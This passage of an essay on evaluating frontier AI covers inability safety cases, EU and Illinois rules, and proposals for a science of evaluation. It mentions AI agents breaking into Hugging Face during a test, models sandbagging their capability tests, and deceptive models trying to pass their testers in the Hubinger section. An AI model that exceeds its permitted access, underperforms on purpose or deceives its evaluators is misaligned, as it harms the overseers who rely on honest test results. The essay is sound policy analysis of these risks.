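The gap between the appearance of a precursor ability and that of the dangerous ability matters because developers test only at intervals. Suppose a developer tests a model after 4, 16 and 64 units of training computation, and the precursor appears at 10 units. The test at 16 gives a warning in time if the dangerous ability appears at 30, but not if it appears at 14, because both abilities are then already present. A single cause, such as a better training method, might also produce both at once.

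Events since 2024 mostly support this pessimism about forecasts. METR ran out of sufficiently hard tasks for its tests, and the AI Futures Project was surprised by how much AI was speeding up research. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so checking the model just before release would have been too late to prevent the break-in.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify all these assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. They would stop development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions very probably hold. They also think nobody can currently justify the assumptions about autonomous harm, so their rule would halt development of any system capable enough to raise that concern. People who think such a system could cause a catastrophe may welcome this, but the rule would also stop harmless systems whose developers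 couldn't prove them harmless. Whether the rule is a good one depends on how much worse it is to approve a dangerous system than to stop a harmless one.

### How an inability argument works

Engineers in some dangerous industries have to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. The simplest kind for an AI system is an inability argument. As *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it, the developer claims that the system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries, divides this claim into "red lines", and gives evidence that the system hasn't crossed any of them.

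Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for hacking. Simplified, it runs as follows.

1. The developer identifies the easiest ways in which the system could cause serious harm. One is that it lets a technically minded non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could.
2. If the system can't make these easy attacks possible, harder ones are unlikely to be a concern.
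3. Capture-the-flag exercises are a good substitute for the real attacks, and the pass mark matches what an apprentice can do unaided.
4. The system scores below that mark, both when it works alone and when it helps a person.
5. The testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities, and the system wasn't sandbagging.
6. The system therefore poses no unacceptable risk from known kinds of attack.

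The developer cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so it promises to monitor how people use the system, revise the safety case if a new kind appears, and withdraw the system quickly in an emergency.

Only the fourth step is a test result. The others rest on expert judgement, experiments with people, and some assumptions for which the template gives no evidence, such as that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a score might be too low. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", ways in which the argument could fail. The developer may not know about some methods of attack because governments keep them secret. A hostile state may have better data for fine-tuning than the testers. The testers may have an incentive to choose tasks that the system does badly on, because the company wants to release it. A company may be reluctant to withdraw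 a profitable model even in an emergency.

The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions assign probabilities. This could make a large difference. If an argument needs five claims, and each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. The remaining 41% is the chance that the argument gives no grounds for confidence, not the chance of a disaster, since a system may be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong.

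An inability argument also fails once the system is able to do the harm. Developers relied mainly on such arguments in 2024, according to Goemans and colleagues. OpenAI would need a different argument for Astra, now that the model has reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It could argue that safeguards prevent the harm, or that the model can be trusted not to cause it. The second argument is about propensity, for which behavioural tests are weaker evidence.

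Specialists in older industries object to the whole approach. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out most of the practice. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. Engineers test what happens when a bird hits it, but those tests are only part of the argument that it is safe. A developer who trains a model first and then argues that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong has left out the rest of that argument. In the worst case, the result is "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin before training, cover choices such as which data to include, and continue until the developer retires the system.

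Aircraft engineers know fairly well how a change to a wing will affect the aircraft, but AI developers often have to test a model to find out what it can do. Evidence about a model's design therefore can't replace capability tests, but it could support them. For example, if a model failed biology tests after its developer removed dangerous biology from the training data, there would be more reason to think it really lacked the knowledge than if the failure were the only evidence.

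### Where the law relies on evaluation

Europe and Illinois both build evaluation into their rules for advanced AI, but for different purposes. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act uses it to decide which models are classed as having "systemic risk" and so face stricter rules. Benchmarks can help to show that a model has the high-impact capabilities required for this class. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law also presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also place a model in the class itself, and it can revise the threshold and add benchmarks as technology changes.

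The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Testing against this definition is a comparison, one of the three motives. A high score brings extra duties, so a developer who wants to avoid them has little reason to elicit its model's best performance. The computing threshold is a cruder measure, but a developer can't get under it by testing badly.

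*Article 55* requires providers of these models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The requirements for standardised and state-of-the-art methods can conflict, because a protocol becomes standard when many people agree on it and keep it fixed, while the best elicitation methods may change within months. A provider that followed last year's standard exactly could miss capabilities that this year's scaffold would reveal. According to the preamble, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 114*, providers should evaluate a model particularly before first putting it on the market, and may use either internal or independent external testing.

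*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that from January 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The rule applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models, and reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A company that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

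Such an auditor checks a company's conduct rather than its model. Each developer must publish a framework that states which capabilities it would treat as potentially catastrophic and how it would respond, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the framework must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models. If a company chose weak tests and a high threshold, then followed its framework, an auditor who judged only compliance could give it a good report, so a clean audit doesn't show that the model is safe. The audit would still be useful because it could catch a company that skipped its own tests, and publication lets outsiders criticise a poor framework.

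Developers agreed to auditors under the White House Accord of September 2026. The value of the auditors' approval will depend on whether they can test the models or only inspect the companies' procedures.

### What should a science of evaluation aim for?

Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) argues that evaluation should develop as aviation did. Early aviators mainly tried to make planes fly reliably. Between about 1920 and 1950, companies and governments agreed on basic standards, and after about 1960 detailed rules backed by statistics took over. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, thinks evaluation is still in the early stage. It cites a study in which small changes in prompt format moved accuracy by up to 76 points. A mature field would be "ready for law", meaning that experts would agree on the methods and on what should follow from each result,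 and evaluators could state that the chance of a bad outcome under normal use is below, say, 1 in 10,000.

Such a statement is possible for average behaviour, but it takes about 30,000 representative trials. "Normal use" is the difficult part, because people keep finding new uses for general-purpose models and some of them are attackers. Apollo also suggests reporting how much effort it took to elicit a behaviour, which fits misuse better. An evaluator might say that the best available method needed 10¹⁰ computing operations to produce the behaviour once. This is more informative than a pass or fail, but the asymmetry between "can" and "cannot" remains. The figure is only an upper bound on the computation an attacker needs, since somebody may find a more efficient method.

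In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) put more weight on what happens after release. They draw three lessons from the history of medicines, cars and aircraft: measures must track real-world performance, testers must keep revising them, and somebody must fund lasting institutions. After COVID-19 vaccines were released, for instance, an American database of reported side effects helped reveal a heart inflammation that mostly affected young males, and officials changed the dosing advice for boys aged 12 to 17. Similarly, an AI developer could learn that users often misunderstand code that works, then add a test of how readable the code is.

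Weidinger and colleagues call for "use-inspired basic research", which partly removes the division between understanding and certifying. It studies the properties of AI systems that matter in practice, and each failure in use helps improve the next round of tests. They report that by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it. Better testing is also expensive. Running the HELM benchmarks once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on graphics processors for the open ones.

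Learning from incidents works well for frequent harms that society can survive, such as car crashes and drug side effects, but much less well for a catastrophe that has never happened and must not happen even once. A regulator could sensibly rely on Weidinger and colleagues' approach for medical advice or teaching, but would need something more for biological weapons.

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2023) proposes testing the developer as well as the model. He accepts behavioural tests for capabilities, because fine-tuning should usually bring out an ability that a model is hiding. He thinks these tests are inadequate for detecting whether a model is deceiving its testers, since a deceptive model would try to pass. He would therefore ask the developer to show that it understands what kind of model it has produced and why, and would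 require more understanding as models become more capable.

He wants a standard that allows any method of gaining this understanding and would catch dangerous failures, but he admits that nobody has one. Each candidate he considers has a loophole. If developers had to explain which parts of a model produce a behaviour, the useless answer that the whole model does would pass under one existing method. If they had to predict the model's behaviour on new tasks, they could train a similar model and watch what it did, without understanding either model.

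Hubinger's proposal looks better given the theorem Wu and colleagues published three years later. Their parity example shows that a few tests can certify every case when the tester knows the right facts about the system's structure. Testers could in principle learn such facts by understanding the model. But such understanding is a long way off, since Lindsey and colleagues could explain a model's answers to only a minority of short prompts. A law that required full understanding today would stop development, as Barnett and Thiergart's rule would.

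### When approval depends on the test

Hubinger also warns against settling on a standard too early. If passing an inadequate test became "synonymous with safety", companies would have little reason to look for dangers the test couldn't detect. Apollo wants standards strong enough for law, so the two positions conflict mainly over timing. A weak standard may be better than none if regulators revise it often, but companies that have already passed it will have reason to resist a stricter one.

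A test can also become less accurate once approval depends on it, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a regulator requires 300 trials without a dangerous success. A model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. But if a developer tests 20 slightly different versions with that rate and releases one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The regulator sees a perfect record and infers an upper limit of 1% on the model's success rate, although the test offered little protection against such models.

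A test that reveals a fault can be a poor check on the repair. Barnett and Thiergart expect companies to face strong pressure to find quick, incomplete fixes after a bad result. If a developer retrains a model on the requests it failed, the model's score on them will rise, but its responses to similar requests outside the test may not change.

Research benchmarks have this problem too, as the recited answers in ERNIE's case show, because a high score is good publicity even when no regulator is involved. The stakes are higher when a product needs approval, since failing a test may keep it off the market. Researchers may also rely on a company to describe its failures frankly, and the company may be less forthcoming if a regulator will read the same account.

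Regulators can limit the damage by writing new tasks for each application, keeping them secret, and counting every version a developer has tested. In the example with 20 versions, requiring 600 clean trials instead of 300 would cut the chance of a wrong pass from 63% to about 5%. Regulators could also leave some diagnostic tests out of the approval decision, so that developers could report failures on them without risking the product's release.
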